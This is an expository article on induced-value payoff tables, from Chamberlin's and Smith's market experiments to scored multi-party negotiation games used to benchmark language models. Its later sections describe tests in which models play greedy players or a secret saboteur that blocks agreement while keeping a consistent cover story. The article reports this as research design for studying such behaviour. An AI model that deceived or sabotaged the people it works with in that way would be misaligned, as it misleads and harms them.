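# Induced-value payoff tables as ground truth in multi-party negotiation games

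## How can an experimenter give a person a preference?

An induced-value payoff table is a private sheet that lists what its holder will earn from each possible outcome of an experiment. In a negotiation experiment, the outcomes are deals and the earnings are points or money. Economists developed the method for laboratory markets and two-person bargaining, mostly between the late 1940s and the early 1980s. Researchers have since used it for negotiations in larger groups and, more recently, among language models.

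In a real negotiation, observers usually cannot tell what each party wants. A union that settles for a 3 per cent raise may have been ready to take 2 per cent, or it may have been close to striking, and its negotiators have good reason not to reveal which. An observer therefore cannot check a guess about the union's priorities or show that a better settlement was possible. If a researcher sets out beforehand what every possible settlement is worth to each side, and pays the participants accordingly, both judgments can be checked against those values.

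Even some economists have found the idea hard to see. Vernon Smith, who received a Nobel prize in 2002 for pioneering market experiments, gives an example in *Method in Experiment* (2002). He had been comparing procedures a group can use to decide how much to spend on a public good, something all its members share. Each participant had a payoff table, so Smith could calculate the best allocation and measure how close each procedure came to it. A fellow laureate objected that anyone who knew the best allocation could simply impose it, without using a procedure. Smith thought this missed the whole purpose of the experiment, because nobody ever knows the best allocation in the field, while in the laboratory the designer knows it and the participants do not.

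Using payoff tables as ground truth assumes that participants want what their tables reward. But people come to the laboratory with their own values, which economists call homegrown values, and a number on a sheet of paper may not displace them. Smith's induced value theory explains when it does.

### From classroom cards to payoff tables

The practice of assigning preferences came well before the theory. Edward Chamberlin, a Harvard economist, published an account of his classroom markets in 1948, and *Early Development of Experimental Economics at the Interdisciplinary Crossroads* (Lee, 2007) describes the 1952 session in which Smith took part as a graduate student. Chamberlin gave half the class cards with a maximum buying price and the other half cards with a minimum selling price. The students walked around the room, bargained in pairs and reported their trades. Chamberlin then drew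 the supply and demand curves implied by the cards and showed the class that neither the prices nor the quantity traded had come near the point where the curves crossed. He saw the exercise mainly as a teaching device, and he could say exactly how far the trades had missed the prediction only because he had written the cards.

Smith used the cards a few years later at Purdue University but changed the trading rules. In his version, an oral double auction, buyers and sellers called out their offers to the whole room, each new offer had to improve on the standing one, and the market reopened for several periods. Between 1956 and 1960, prices and quantities in most of his markets converged quickly on the predicted point.

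Neither man had explained why a student should treat the number on a card as a real limit. The worry goes back at least to Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer who was one of the first people to draw supply and demand curves. He conceded in the nineteenth century that "men's minds do not remain constant for five minutes together". In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that a seller's lowest acceptable price is a level of aspiration, which moves as the seller learns what the market will bear. William Starbuck, a behavioural scientist, used the same concept in 1963 to criticise Smith's first published experiments. Lee conjectures that this exchange led Smith to look for a firmer basis for the limits. Smith credited the psychologist Sidney Siegel, and both accounts may be right. The solution was to pay people. If the experimenter pays a buyer the difference between the number on the card and the price,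 the buyer loses money at any price above that number, so the limit no longer depends on a state of mind that can drift.

Economists had already begun to distrust unpaid answers. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) traces the practice of paying participants partly to a dispute over a 1931 study, in which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone asked people to choose between imaginary bundles of hats, coats and shoes. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman called such responses "valueless because the subject cannot know how he would react". Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart answered in 1951 with real breakfasts of bacon and eggs, and required each participant to eat everything they chose. The choices were now real, but participants still brought their own tastes, which the experimenters had to estimate from those choices. With induced value, the experimenter supplies the preference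 and observes how people act on it.

Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker brought payoff tables to bargaining in 1960. They studied bilateral monopoly, in which one seller and one buyer must agree on a price and a quantity, and they let each player see only their own payoffs. They reported that pairs nonetheless tended towards the Pareto-efficient quantity, at which neither player can be made better off without making the other worse off. Swinth (1969), in *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making*, objected that features of the set-up severely limited what anyone could infer from this result. Payoff tables remained in use after the dispute.

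Smith worked out the theory in seminars at Purdue between 1964 and 1967. He published it as *Experimental economics: Induced value theory* (1976) and extended it in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982).

### The derivation

Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, starts from a minimal assumption he calls nonsatiation. If two options differ only in that one pays more, and choosing costs nothing, a person who decides for themselves always takes the one that pays more. If *U*(*M*) is the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from an amount of money *M*, nonsatiation means that *U* is an increasing function.

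Now let the experimenter pay a player *R*(*x*) if outcome *x* comes about. The player's utility from *x* is *U*(*R*(*x*)). Take any other outcome *y*. Because *U* is increasing,

*U*(*R*(*x*)) > *U*(*R*(*y*)) exactly when *R*(*x*) > *R*(*y*).

The player therefore ranks the outcomes by their payoffs in the table, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the shape of *U*. A player who values the hundredth dollar as much as the first would rank the outcomes in the same order as a player who barely values the hundredth.

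Suppose an experimenter promises to pay a buyer in a laboratory market $5 for the first unit the buyer acquires, $4 for the second and $2.50 for the third. At a market price of $3, one unit earns the buyer $2, two units earn $3, and three units earn $2.50, so the buyer should stop at two. At $4.50 the buyer should take one unit, and at $2 all three. The quantities the buyer should take at each price form the buyer's demand curve, which the experimenter knows before anybody makes an offer. Adding up all the buyers' quantities at each price gives the market's demand curve.

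Smith gives the general version with calculus. If *R*(*q*) is the total that a buyer receives for *q* units and *p* is the price, the buyer chooses *q* to maximise *U*[*R*(*q*) − *pq*]. At the maximum, [*R*′(*q*) − *p*]·*U*′ = 0. Since *U*′ is positive, the bracketed term must be zero, so *R*′(*q*) = *p*. The buyer therefore buys until the redemption value of the last unit equals its price, whatever the form of the unknown function *U*.

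Negotiations usually involve trading one thing against another, and a second example in the same paper covers that case. Each member of a group keeps some amount *y* of a private good, the group has to agree on an amount *X* of a public good, and the experimenter pays each member *V*(*y*, *X*). The rate at which a member should be willing to give up *y* for a little more *X* is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, (*U*′·*V*<sub>X</sub>)/(*U*′·*V*<sub>y</sub>). *U*′ cancels again, leaving *V*<sub>X</sub>/*V*<sub>y</sub>, which the experimenter chose. The experimenter can also choose payoffs so that more *X* raises some members' pay and lowers others', which gives the group a conflict of interest whose exact size the experimenter knows.

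Smith answered the complaint that this is artificial by arguing that economies are full of induced values. A share certificate is worth something only because it gives the holder a claim on a company's earnings and assets. Without that claim, an investor would have no more reason to buy Chrysler stock than a participant has to buy worthless tokens.

### What has to hold

By 1982 Smith had five conditions, which Healy (2026) explains with examples in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. The first is nonsatiation, meaning that a player always prefers more money to less. Without it, the higher payoffs in the table no longer reflect the player's preferences. A player who is indifferent to anything beyond $20 will value a $20 deal and a $25 deal equally, and a researcher who works from the table will wrongly record a mistake if the player takes the $20 deal over the $25 one.

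Saliency requires that what players do determines what they earn, and that they understand how. A fee for turning up is not salient, because everyone gets it whatever they do. A negotiator who receives a flat $15 and a sheet of points has only been asked to care about the points. Smith thought that asking people to act as if profits were real could be informative, though the results would depend more on the particular experimenter, the group of participants and the difficulty of the task. He also saw that points might work without money, because people often enjoy scoring well. If that enjoyment rises with the score, it takes the place of *U* in the derivation. But enjoyment interferes with the induced preference when it comes from something else, such as beating another negotiator.

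The most important condition in negotiation is reward dominance, which means that the reward must outweigh everything else the player cares about in the experiment. The most obvious competing concern is effort. A buyer who can get a unit for exactly its redemption value earns nothing by trading, and won't trade if doing so takes any effort. Experimenters therefore often add a small commission; Smith paid 5 cents in markets he ran with Stanford undergraduates and with schoolteachers at Purdue. He also advised making rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task. These measures work well enough in practice, but they leave a problem that he called a "principle of indeterminacy". The experimenter knows the gross value of an outcome to the player but never the net value, because nobody observes how burdensome the player found the thinking. A negotiator who accepts a decent deal without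 discovering better ones may have misread the table, or may have read it correctly and wanted to stop.

People can also care about the outcomes themselves. If a payoff sheet pays a committed conservationist to support a dam, the money competes with a homegrown value and may not outweigh it. This is one reason experimenters have often given their goods and options neutral names, or no names at all.

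Participants may also care about what other people earn. In bargaining experiments that John Nash and three colleagues published in 1954, players in symmetric positions often agreed on equal shares. The researchers advised later experimenters to use asymmetric games, so that no division would look obviously fair. Roth takes this advice as an admission that concern for fairness can overwhelm the motives an experimenter is trying to induce, in which case the participants are playing a different game from the one the experimenter designed. Later experiments on committees tested how strong this effect is.

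Smith's defence here was to show each player only their own payoffs, so that nobody could see others' earnings and equalise them. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews a 1975 experiment by Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen in which players knew each other's payoffs. Pairs of students sat at a table and divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. A standard theory due to Nash, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains, predicts 30 chips each. All ten pairs split the chips 40 to 20, so that each player took home 40 cents.

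Keeping payoffs private has drawbacks, though. Healy asks whether economists should want to rule out concern for others at all. In markets the case for doing so is fairly strong, since Smith found across eight experiments that complete information about payoffs slowed convergence to the competitive price. But he also observed that two players who do not know each other's payoffs cannot deliberately pick out a cooperative outcome, and finding that outcome is much of what negotiators are trying to do. People who may talk freely can also tell each other their payoffs, or lie about them. If the experimenter allows this, privacy is guaranteed only at the start, but forbidding it rules out a good part of what negotiators do.

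Parallelism, the last of the five, is the claim that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it when the relevant conditions are alike. Healy points out that an experimenter who only wants to test a theory in the abstract doesn't need it. Neither does a researcher who wants to know what a player in the laboratory prefers, because the table can accurately record that even if the same person would behave differently with a job at stake. Smith asked critics who called experiments unrealistic to name the missing element, to say whether the theory under test included it, and to produce field data showing that it mattered. He noted that nobody objects to testing relativity during a solar eclipse because eclipses are rare. His argument is reasonable for tests of theory, but evidence from real disputes is still needed to show whether negotiators behave there as they do in the laboratory.

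### Risk, and payment in lottery tickets

The derivation above requires only that *U* be increasing, but it applies only to certain outcomes. When outcomes are risky, two negotiators with the same payoff table and increasing utility functions can prefer different choices. Suppose a negotiator can accept a deal worth $50 now, or hold out for a 70 per cent chance of one worth $80 and otherwise get nothing. Holding out pays $56 on average, so it is better for a negotiator whose utility is proportional to money. If utility is instead the square root of money, accepting is better, because it yields about 7.1 units of utility, while holding out yields about 6.3 on average.

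This was a serious obstacle to testing theories of bargaining. Nash's theory takes the players' utilities as its input, and *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) explains that a proper test requires knowing the utility of every possible agreement to each bargainer. Earlier experimenters had mostly treated money and utility as the same thing. In 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf got round the problem with what they called binary lottery games. (The statistician Cedric Smith had proposed a similar device in 1961.) Each player has one large prize and one small prize, and the players bargain over lottery tickets. A player who gets 40 per cent of the tickets has a 40 per cent chance of the large prize and otherwise receives the small one.

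Utility scales have no natural zero or unit, so one may set the utility of the large prize at 1 and that of the small prize at 0. A player with a share *p* of the tickets then has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, whatever the player feels about risk. If the dollars in the example above were tickets out of a hundred, accepting would give a 50 per cent chance of the large prize, and holding out would give 70 per cent of 80 per cent, or 56 per cent. Anyone who prefers a better chance of the large prize should therefore hold out.

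Because the design removed the effect of risk attitudes, at least in theory, Roth and Malouf could isolate the effect of information. In one of their games the large prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other, and the small prize was zero. Nash's theory predicts an equal split of the tickets. Equal expected earnings would require 75 per cent for the $1.25 player and 25 per cent for the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. The eight pairs who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally, with the $1.25 player getting 2.5 points less on average. Among the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the $1.25 player got an average of 34.6 points more.

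In a follow-up experiment with prizes of $20 and $5, the outcome depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts. Roth and Schoumaker suggest that this knowledge changes what bargainers expect their opponents to accept, rather than what they want. A player who cares only about winning the $20 prize may still concede tickets because the other player seems set on equal money. If so, the payoffs still correctly describe what each player wants, even though they do not predict the deal. The players may instead have a preference for fairness, and the shares alone cannot show which explanation is right.

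In theory, lottery tickets neutralise attitudes to risk for people who prefer a higher chance of the large prize and who treat a lottery over lottery tickets as equivalent to the single overall chance it implies. But Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, reported that real participants fall well short of risk neutrality, the pattern of always choosing the highest average payoff. Two groups faced the same kinds of choices between gambles, one paid in money and the other in tickets. The group paid in tickets strayed further from risk neutrality. The gap widened when participants could easily look up the averages, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain it.

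According to Oechssler and Sofianos, in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (2019), that result effectively stopped researchers from using the method. Its use revived somewhat after Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013), tested a stripped-down version and found a statistically significant shift towards risk neutrality. Oechssler and Sofianos then tried the procedure on 119 people in Heidelberg, using two standard tests of risk attitude. Each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning 5 euros, so everyone should have made the risk-neutral choice if the procedure worked. In one test 34 per cent did, in the other 17 per cent, and only a tenth did so in both. On the one test that could be compared directly, the choices looked much like those of 947 people whom the same laboratory had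 paid in money. Tickets therefore moved choices further from risk neutrality in the first of the three studies, moved them closer in the second, and had no apparent effect in the third. None of the studies supports treating a player as risk neutral merely because the pay comes in tickets. Paying people the average result of many repetitions of the same choice may work better. Oechssler and Sofianos cite two experiments in which this brought behaviour much closer to risk neutrality.

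Payoff tables alone can therefore identify only some choices as mistakes. Signing a deal worth 45 points when a guaranteed fallback is worth 50 is a mistake by the table, whatever the player's attitude to risk. But a player who turns down 55 points in the hope of 80, and ends up with the 50, may have made a bad decision or a reasonable gamble. Telling which requires knowing how likely the 80 seemed at the time and how much risk the player was willing to bear, and this information isn't in the table.

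## How do score sheets turn a group negotiation into a game with known answers?

A market experiment can get by with a number or two on each participant's card, because the participants bargain only over a price. A planning dispute raises several questions at once, so the designer has to split it into parts before anyone can score it. Each question is an *issue*, and each issue has a short list of *options*. A *deal* takes one option on every issue. Each player's payoff table, or score sheet, gives a number of points for each option, and the player's score for a deal is the sum of the points for the options in it. If deal *x* takes option *x*<sub>k</sub> on issue *k*, and player *i*'s sheet gives *s*<sub>ik</sub>(*x*<sub>k</sub>) points for that option, then with five issues

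*S*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) = *s*<sub>i1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>i2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *s*<sub>i5</sub>(*x*<sub>5</sub>).

Each player also has a *threshold*, the lowest score at which they should accept a deal. It usually equals the value of their best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what they get if the talks fail. A voting rule sets how many players must accept, and any player with a veto must be among them. A deal is *feasible* if it meets the thresholds of enough players to pass under that rule. Because the lists of options are short, the designer can score every possible deal for every player before the game begins.

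### Eight deals over one building site

Suppose a developer, a group of residents and a city government are negotiating over a building site. They have to decide whether the tower will be low or high, whether the park will be small or large, and whether the developer must meet a hiring quota. Each player sees only their own column of points in the payoff table.

| Issue | Developer | Residents | City |
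|---|---|---|---|
| Height: low / high | 0 / 50 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 20 |
| Park: small / large | 30 / 0 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 30 |
| Hiring quota: no / yes | 20 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 50 |
| Threshold | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Three issues with two options each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deals.

| Height, park, quota | Developer | Residents | City | Whose threshold it meets | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, small, no | 50 | 30 | 0 | Developer | no |
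| low, small, yes | 30 | 40 | 50 | City | no |
| low, large, no | 20 | 90 | 30 | Residents | yes |
| low, large, yes | 0 | 100 | 80 | Residents, City | yes |
| high, small, no | 100 | 0 | 20 | Developer | yes |
| high, small, yes | 80 | 10 | 70 | Developer, City | yes |
| high, large, no | 70 | 60 | 50 | all three | yes |
| high, large, yes | 50 | 70 | 100 | all three | yes |

If all three must agree, only the last two deals are feasible. Both are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other deal gives one player more without giving another less. Four of the infeasible deals are also Pareto-efficient, including one that leaves the residents with nothing. Efficiency is therefore a weak test in this game, because a deal drawn at random would pass it three times out of four.

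The developer and the residents disagree on every issue, but both can gain from a trade because they care about the issues to different degrees. Suppose they start from a low tower, a small park and no quota, then switch to a high tower and a large park. The developer gains 50 points on one issue and loses 30 on the other, while the residents lose 30 and gain 60. The city also gains 50. An observer who heard only the opposing demands might not guess that such a trade existed.

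The two feasible deals differ only in the quota. Adopting it gives the developer 20 fewer points, the residents 10 more and the city 50 more. The score sheets don't determine who should concede, but they do show which deals each player should refuse and which could be improved for one player without leaving another worse off. The designer also has to decide whether reaching a threshold is enough. Both feasible deals give at least one player exactly their threshold score, so the game would have no feasible deal if players had to exceed it.

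### From the classroom to the harbour

The group games that researchers now give to language models grew out of teaching exercises. Howard Raiffa, a decision analyst, started a negotiation course at Harvard Business School and described it in *Teaching the Art and Science of Negotiation* (Raiffa, 1984). About 200 students might take it in a year, so he could have 100 pairs play the same game with the same confidential instructions. In one game, a halfway house is selling its building to a property developer. Raiffa privately tells the seller not to take less than $300,000 and the buyer not to pay more than $550,000. One pair might settle at $325,000 and another at $500,000. Some sellers misread their instructions and take $275,000, while other pairs settle at $575,000, which is more than the buyer should pay. Without the confidential limits, these last two deals would look like ordinary hard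 or soft bargaining.

In a second exercise, a police association and a city negotiate over salaries, holidays, patrol cars and the fate of 14 suspended officers. When the pairs compare results, the students find that both sides in one pair scored higher than their counterparts in another, and at first they think somebody has made a mistake. This could not happen with a single issue such as price, because whatever the seller gains the buyer loses. With several issues, a pair can miss a trade that would have helped both sides, and students can see this by comparing scores. Raiffa's 1982 textbook, *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, follows the same progression, from two parties and one issue to many parties and many issues.

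James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar at Harvard Business School, says researchers use such games because it is very hard to do good social science on something nobody has specified beforehand. An experimenter has to fix most things, vary one and see what happens. The Program on Negotiation reports his argument in *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*, an account of a Harvard teaching seminar.

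Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning at MIT, applied scoring to public disputes with many parties. *Scorable Games* (Susskind, 1985) presents Harborco, a game in which a consortium wants to build a deepwater port. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Harborco* explains, the consortium needs a federal licence, which requires the support of at least four of five other parties: environmentalists, labour unions, rival ports, a federal department and the state governor. They negotiate over which industries may locate near the port, environmental damage, hiring preferences for union members, federal aid and compensation for the other ports. Susskind counts 55 agreements that meet the minimum conditions for approval, of which only 9 satisfy all six parties. When several groups play at once, some fail to agree and very few reach a unanimous deal, and a teacher can tell the groups that failed exactly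 how many agreements were open to them.

### What a third party changes

If the city withdrew from the building-site game, the developer and the residents would still have the same two feasible deals. The city's presence matters more when the rule doesn't require unanimity. If any two of the three players can pass a deal, four deals pass. The residents and the city can impose a low tower, a large park and a quota, which leaves the developer with nothing. The developer and the city can impose a high tower, a small park and a quota, which leaves the residents with 10 points. The developer and the residents can't impose a deal below the city's threshold, because every deal they should both accept also meets it.

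Vetoes remove some of these possibilities. If the developer has one, the deal that gives the developer nothing can no longer pass. If the residents have one too, only the two unanimous deals remain. A group can also be able to block a deal without being able to pass one. In Harborco, any two of the five other parties can block the licence by refusing together, and negotiators call such a group a blocking coalition.

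Under majority rule, the building-site game has a stable outcome, which is a high tower with a large park and a quota. Compared with any other deal, this one gives at least two of the three players more points, so no pair would both gain by abandoning it. Coalitions can be much less stable when the players have money to divide. *Partnership against Plastic Pollution* (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023) adapts a three-party game of Raiffa's in which the environmental groups BOI, GWA and PCS compete for a contract to clear plastic from the oceans. The contract is worth $105 million a year to BOI and GWA together, $75 million to BOI and PCS, $35 million to GWA and PCS, and $110 million to all three. Any two can sign at any moment and leave the third with nothing.

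Suppose BOI and GWA agree to split their joint 105 into 65 for BOI and 40 for GWA. PCS can then offer BOI 70 of their joint 75 and keep 5. GWA, now left with nothing, can offer PCS 10 of their joint 35 and keep 25. That leaves BOI with nothing, but it can win GWA back by offering 45 of their 105. PCS is then left out again, and the bidding can continue.

Dannecker and colleagues call the game inherently unstable, since an excluded party can always make a better offer. This is true of every two-party contract. To be safe from PCS's offers, BOI would need at least 75 and GWA at least 35, a total of 110, but they have only 105 to share. A few three-way splits are stable, however. If BOI takes 73, GWA 34 and PCS 3, each pair gets more than it could earn alone. The Shapley value, which many people would consider fair, is less secure. It pays each party its average contribution over all the orders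 in which the group could form, which gives BOI 55, GWA 35 and PCS 20. BOI and GWA then have 90 between them and could take 105 by leaving PCS out. A designer can calculate both the stable splits and the Shapley split in advance, but they are separate standards for judging an outcome.

When players may talk in private, the others don't hear some of the bargaining. Dannecker and colleagues let pairs step aside for up to five minutes, and they observe that people speak much more frankly there about cutting out the third party.

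### The six-party game

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts Susskind's exercise to test language models. In one version, a company, Eventix, wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the Ministry of Culture and Sport, which would pay for part of the project, and with the city's governor, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group, the Green Alliance. A deal combines one of four options for the government grant, three for the location of the facilities, three for the environmental impact, five for compensation to the neighbouring cities and four for union hiring, so there are 720 possible deals.

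Every player can score at most 100 points, but the sheets divide them among the issues very differently. Here are the maximum scores on each issue for four of the six players.

| Player | Grant | Location | Environment | Compensation | Hiring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 35 | 14 | 11 | 23 | 17 | 55 |
| Ministry | 40 | 11 | 25 | 15 | 9 | 65 |
| Neighbouring cities | 18 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 12 | 31 |
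| Green Alliance | 0 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

A deal passes if it satisfies at least five of the six players, including both Eventix and the Ministry. Of the 720 deals, 55 pass, and 12 of those satisfy all six.

One possible deal combines a grant of £1.5 billion, a mostly onshore location, precautions to protect seals and whales, £200 million in compensation and two union jobs for every non-union one. It gives Eventix 59 points, the Ministry 74, the neighbouring cities 50 and the Green Alliance 47. Only the Green Alliance falls short of its threshold, by 3 points, so the deal needs the support of both the governor and the union to pass. Now suppose the players agree to improve the environment instead of just protecting it, and reduce the union's share of jobs to half. Eventix loses 7 points on the environment and gains 5 on hiring, ending with 57. The Ministry rises to 81, the neighbouring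 cities fall to 48 and the Green Alliance rises to 77. All four are now above their thresholds, so the deal needs the support of only one of the other two players, the governor or the union.

Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal. The players then take 24 turns in shuffled order, and everyone reads what the others say. They may describe their priorities but may not reveal their numbers. At the end, Eventix proposes a final deal. The researchers look up each player's score for that deal and count the game as a success if the deal is feasible. The players don't cast votes, although the instructions mention a vote. If the deal isn't feasible, each player normally receives a score equal to their threshold. Eventix also earns a bonus of 10 points for unanimous agreement. The written rules are ambiguous about scores exactly equal to a threshold, because the paper defines a feasible deal as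 one that exceeds the thresholds, while the instructions only forbid players to accept less than their threshold.

Because all the talk is public, different listeners can take the same remark as different offers. In one game, a language model playing the Green Alliance and instructed to be greedy offered to support the others' preferences on hiring, the grant and compensation if they would back it on the environment. The Green Alliance would lose no points by conceding those three issues, because it scores nothing on them. The union could take the remark as an offer on hiring, Eventix as an offer on the grant, and the neighbouring cities as an offer on compensation. But the Green Alliance could not have kept all these promises, because Eventix wants to pay no compensation and the neighbouring cities want £400 million. If there had been only one listener, it would have been clear whose preferences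 the speaker meant to support.

### A vote on every proposal

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) turns this design into a repeated game. Five players negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. They negotiate 20 times over different projects and can carry a record of how much they trust one another from one negotiation to the next. In each round of a negotiation, one player proposes a complete deal and gives a reason, and the other four vote on it without seeing each other's votes. The proposer counts as voting in favour. The negotiation ends when a deal gets four of the five votes, or without agreement after 15 rounds.

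One of the five is secretly a saboteur, whose threshold is above 100 points, the most any deal could bring. When the saboteur votes no, a deal needs yes votes from all of the other four, so any one of them can block it. Between 7 and 10 of the 1,024 deals meet the thresholds of all four, depending on the project.

Because the voting procedure differs, success rates from the two games cannot be compared directly. In the six-party game, the researchers apply the thresholds themselves, so a final deal cannot pass with the vote of a player who should have refused it. Sarker and colleagues count the votes as cast. A player who misreads the score sheet can therefore help pass a deal below its own threshold, as some language models often did, so Sarker and colleagues report such agreements separately.

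Ending the game at the first successful vote also means that a player who refuses a deal above their threshold is gambling on a better one. Sarker and colleagues build this into the roles by instructing some players, the hard bargainers, to concede only once they have evidence that the others are unlikely to offer more.

### Making a game harder

The simplest way to make a game harder is to raise the thresholds. In the building-site game, raising the residents' threshold from 60 to 65 rules out the feasible deal without the quota, and raising the developer's from 50 to 55 rules out the one with it. Raising both leaves no feasible deal. By changing only the thresholds, Abdelnabi and colleagues reduced the number of feasible deals in their game from 55 to 30 and then to 17, and the number that suit all six players from 12 to 4 and then to 2. A deal picked at random would be feasible about 7.6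 per cent of the time in the original game and 2.4 per cent in the hardest version. GPT-4, the best model they tested, succeeded in 81 per cent of games in the original version and 30 per cent in the hardest.

Designers can also choose who has to give way. In the main set of games by Sarker and colleagues, the two hard bargainers want different options on one issue. Neither option is acceptable to all four honest players, so a third serves as the compromise. On average, a hard bargainer scores about 17 points less in the best feasible deal than in their ideal deal, while the other honest players lose almost nothing. For a second set with only one hard bargainer, the researchers rewrote the sheets so that the other honest players lose about 15 points as well. If they had changed only the instructions, agreement could have become nearly automatic.

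Neutral issues tend to make a game easier, because a player who scores zero on an issue can support anyone's preference there without losing points. Abdelnabi and colleagues created three new games with 57 feasible deals each. In two of them, almost every player cared about almost every issue, and GPT-4 succeeded in 65 and 70 per cent of games. In the third, where more players were neutral on more issues, it succeeded in 86 per cent, so the number of feasible deals does not fully measure how hard a game is. The researchers suggest that when everyone cares about every issue, two deals with nearly the same score for one player can attract very different numbers of supporters, so small concessions do not lead steadily towards agreement. The third game also had 34 deals that suited all six players, against 21 and 18 in the others, so neutrality may not fully explain the higher success rate.

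Unanimity is easier with fewer players because any deal that satisfies six players also satisfies any five of them. Removing a player therefore leaves the set of unanimous deals the same or makes it larger. GPT-4 reached unanimous agreement in 33 per cent of games with six players and 90 per cent of games with three.

### What a sum of scores leaves out

Adding up points assumes that an option is worth the same whatever happens on the other issues. In the building-site game, a large park always adds 60 points to the residents' score. Real residents might care about the park mainly if a high tower would overshadow their street. Suppose a large park is worth 60 points to them beside a high tower but only 10 beside a low one. A sheet with one number for each option can't represent this preference, because the large park would need two different numbers.

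For example, in the six-party game, the Green Alliance's instructions describe its worst outcome as an offshore development that also harms the environment, which suggests that the two together are especially bad. On its score sheet, however, moving from permanent harm to protecting wildlife is worth 25 points wherever the facilities are built.

A designer can avoid the problem by merging the two issues. Height and park would become one issue with four options, each with its own score. In the extreme case, the sheet would list a separate score for every deal and could represent any pattern of preferences. But the six-party game has 19 options and 720 deals, so each player would have to read 720 numbers instead of 19, and an observer trying to infer a player's preferences from the conversation would have to estimate 720. Additive scores keep both tasks manageable but leave out preferences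 that many real negotiators have.

The sheets also fix the issues and options in advance. Sebenius notes that winners of the Program on Negotiation's award for great negotiators tend to reject the problem as first presented to them, and may add parties, remove them or redefine the issues. Score sheets have no values for such changes, even ones that every player would prefer. For example, if the developer offered a public roof garden in place of the park, all three players might prefer it to any listed option, but it would have no score.

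## What is a payoff table the truth about?

Researchers use payoff tables to score deals and also to test whether an observer, either a person or a language model, can work out what a player wants by reading a negotiation. They mark the observer's answer against the player's table, which they call the "ground truth". The table establishes only the player's assigned payoffs, but calling it the ground truth conflates these with three other things: the player's operative preferences (those that actually guide the player's choices), what the player says, and what an ideal reader, who makes perfect use of the evidence, could infer from the conversation.

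### One table, several aims

In the building-site game, the developer's sheet gives 50 points for a high tower, 30 for a small park and 20 for having no hiring quota. What a developer with this sheet will try to get depends on how much it cares about the other players' scores. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who gave their players different incentives to go with the score sheets, describe a player's aim with a formula:

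*f*(*x*) = *w*<sub>i</sub>·*S*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) + the sum over the other players *j* of *w*<sub>j</sub>·*S*\*<sub>j</sub>(*x*).

*S*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the player's own score for deal *x*, *S*\*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is the player's estimate of what *j* would score, and the *w*'s are weights. The player looks for the deal with the highest *f* among those that clear its threshold. A greedy player puts far more weight on its own score than on anyone else's. A compromising player gives its own score no more weight than the others', and a saboteur gives its victim's score a negative weight. The researchers gave the language models these aims in words, so the formula is an idealised version of the instructions.

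Suppose the developer guesses the others' scores correctly and will accept a deal that just reaches its threshold. If it is greedy, it proposes a high tower, a small park and no quota, which gives it 100 points. If it weighs all three players equally, it proposes a high tower, a large park and a quota, because that deal has the highest total score, 220, even though the developer gets only 50 of it. An observer who hears this second developer argue for a large park and a quota will probably conclude that it wants them. The observer is wrong on two of the three issues according to the score sheet, but has correctly understood what this developer is trying to do.

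The repeated game that Sarker and colleagues designed deliberately separates the saboteur's score sheet from its goal and its public statements. The saboteur has a score sheet like everyone else's, but it is instructed to prefer no agreement and to keep its public explanations consistent with a cover identity. No deal can reach its threshold, so the points on its sheet give it no reason to vote for one deal over another. A reader could reconstruct the whole sheet from the cover story without noticing the sabotage, or notice the sabotage without learning anything about the points.

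### Whose mistake is it?

When an observer guesses a player's priorities wrongly, the player may be responsible. The developer might add up its points incorrectly and defend the wrong deal. It might bluff, claiming to hate the quota above all so that it can later "concede" it in exchange for something valuable. Or it might never mention the park. Even a careful observer would misjudge the developer's priorities in the first two cases and would have no evidence about the park in the third.

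Players can also bargain with little regard to their tables. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty, with randomly drawn weights for each side. The final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on the weights, so studying them would reveal much less about what the buyer and seller were supposed to value than about the opening offers.

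Psychologists who study how well people read one another's emotions have similarly found that a reader's score depends partly on the person being read. In *The Influence of Affective Empathy and Autism Spectrum Traits on Empathic Accuracy*, observers judged emotionally expressive people more accurately. The observers' own emotional empathy predicted their accuracy only when the analysis accounted for gender. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* also reports that expressive people were easier to interpret.

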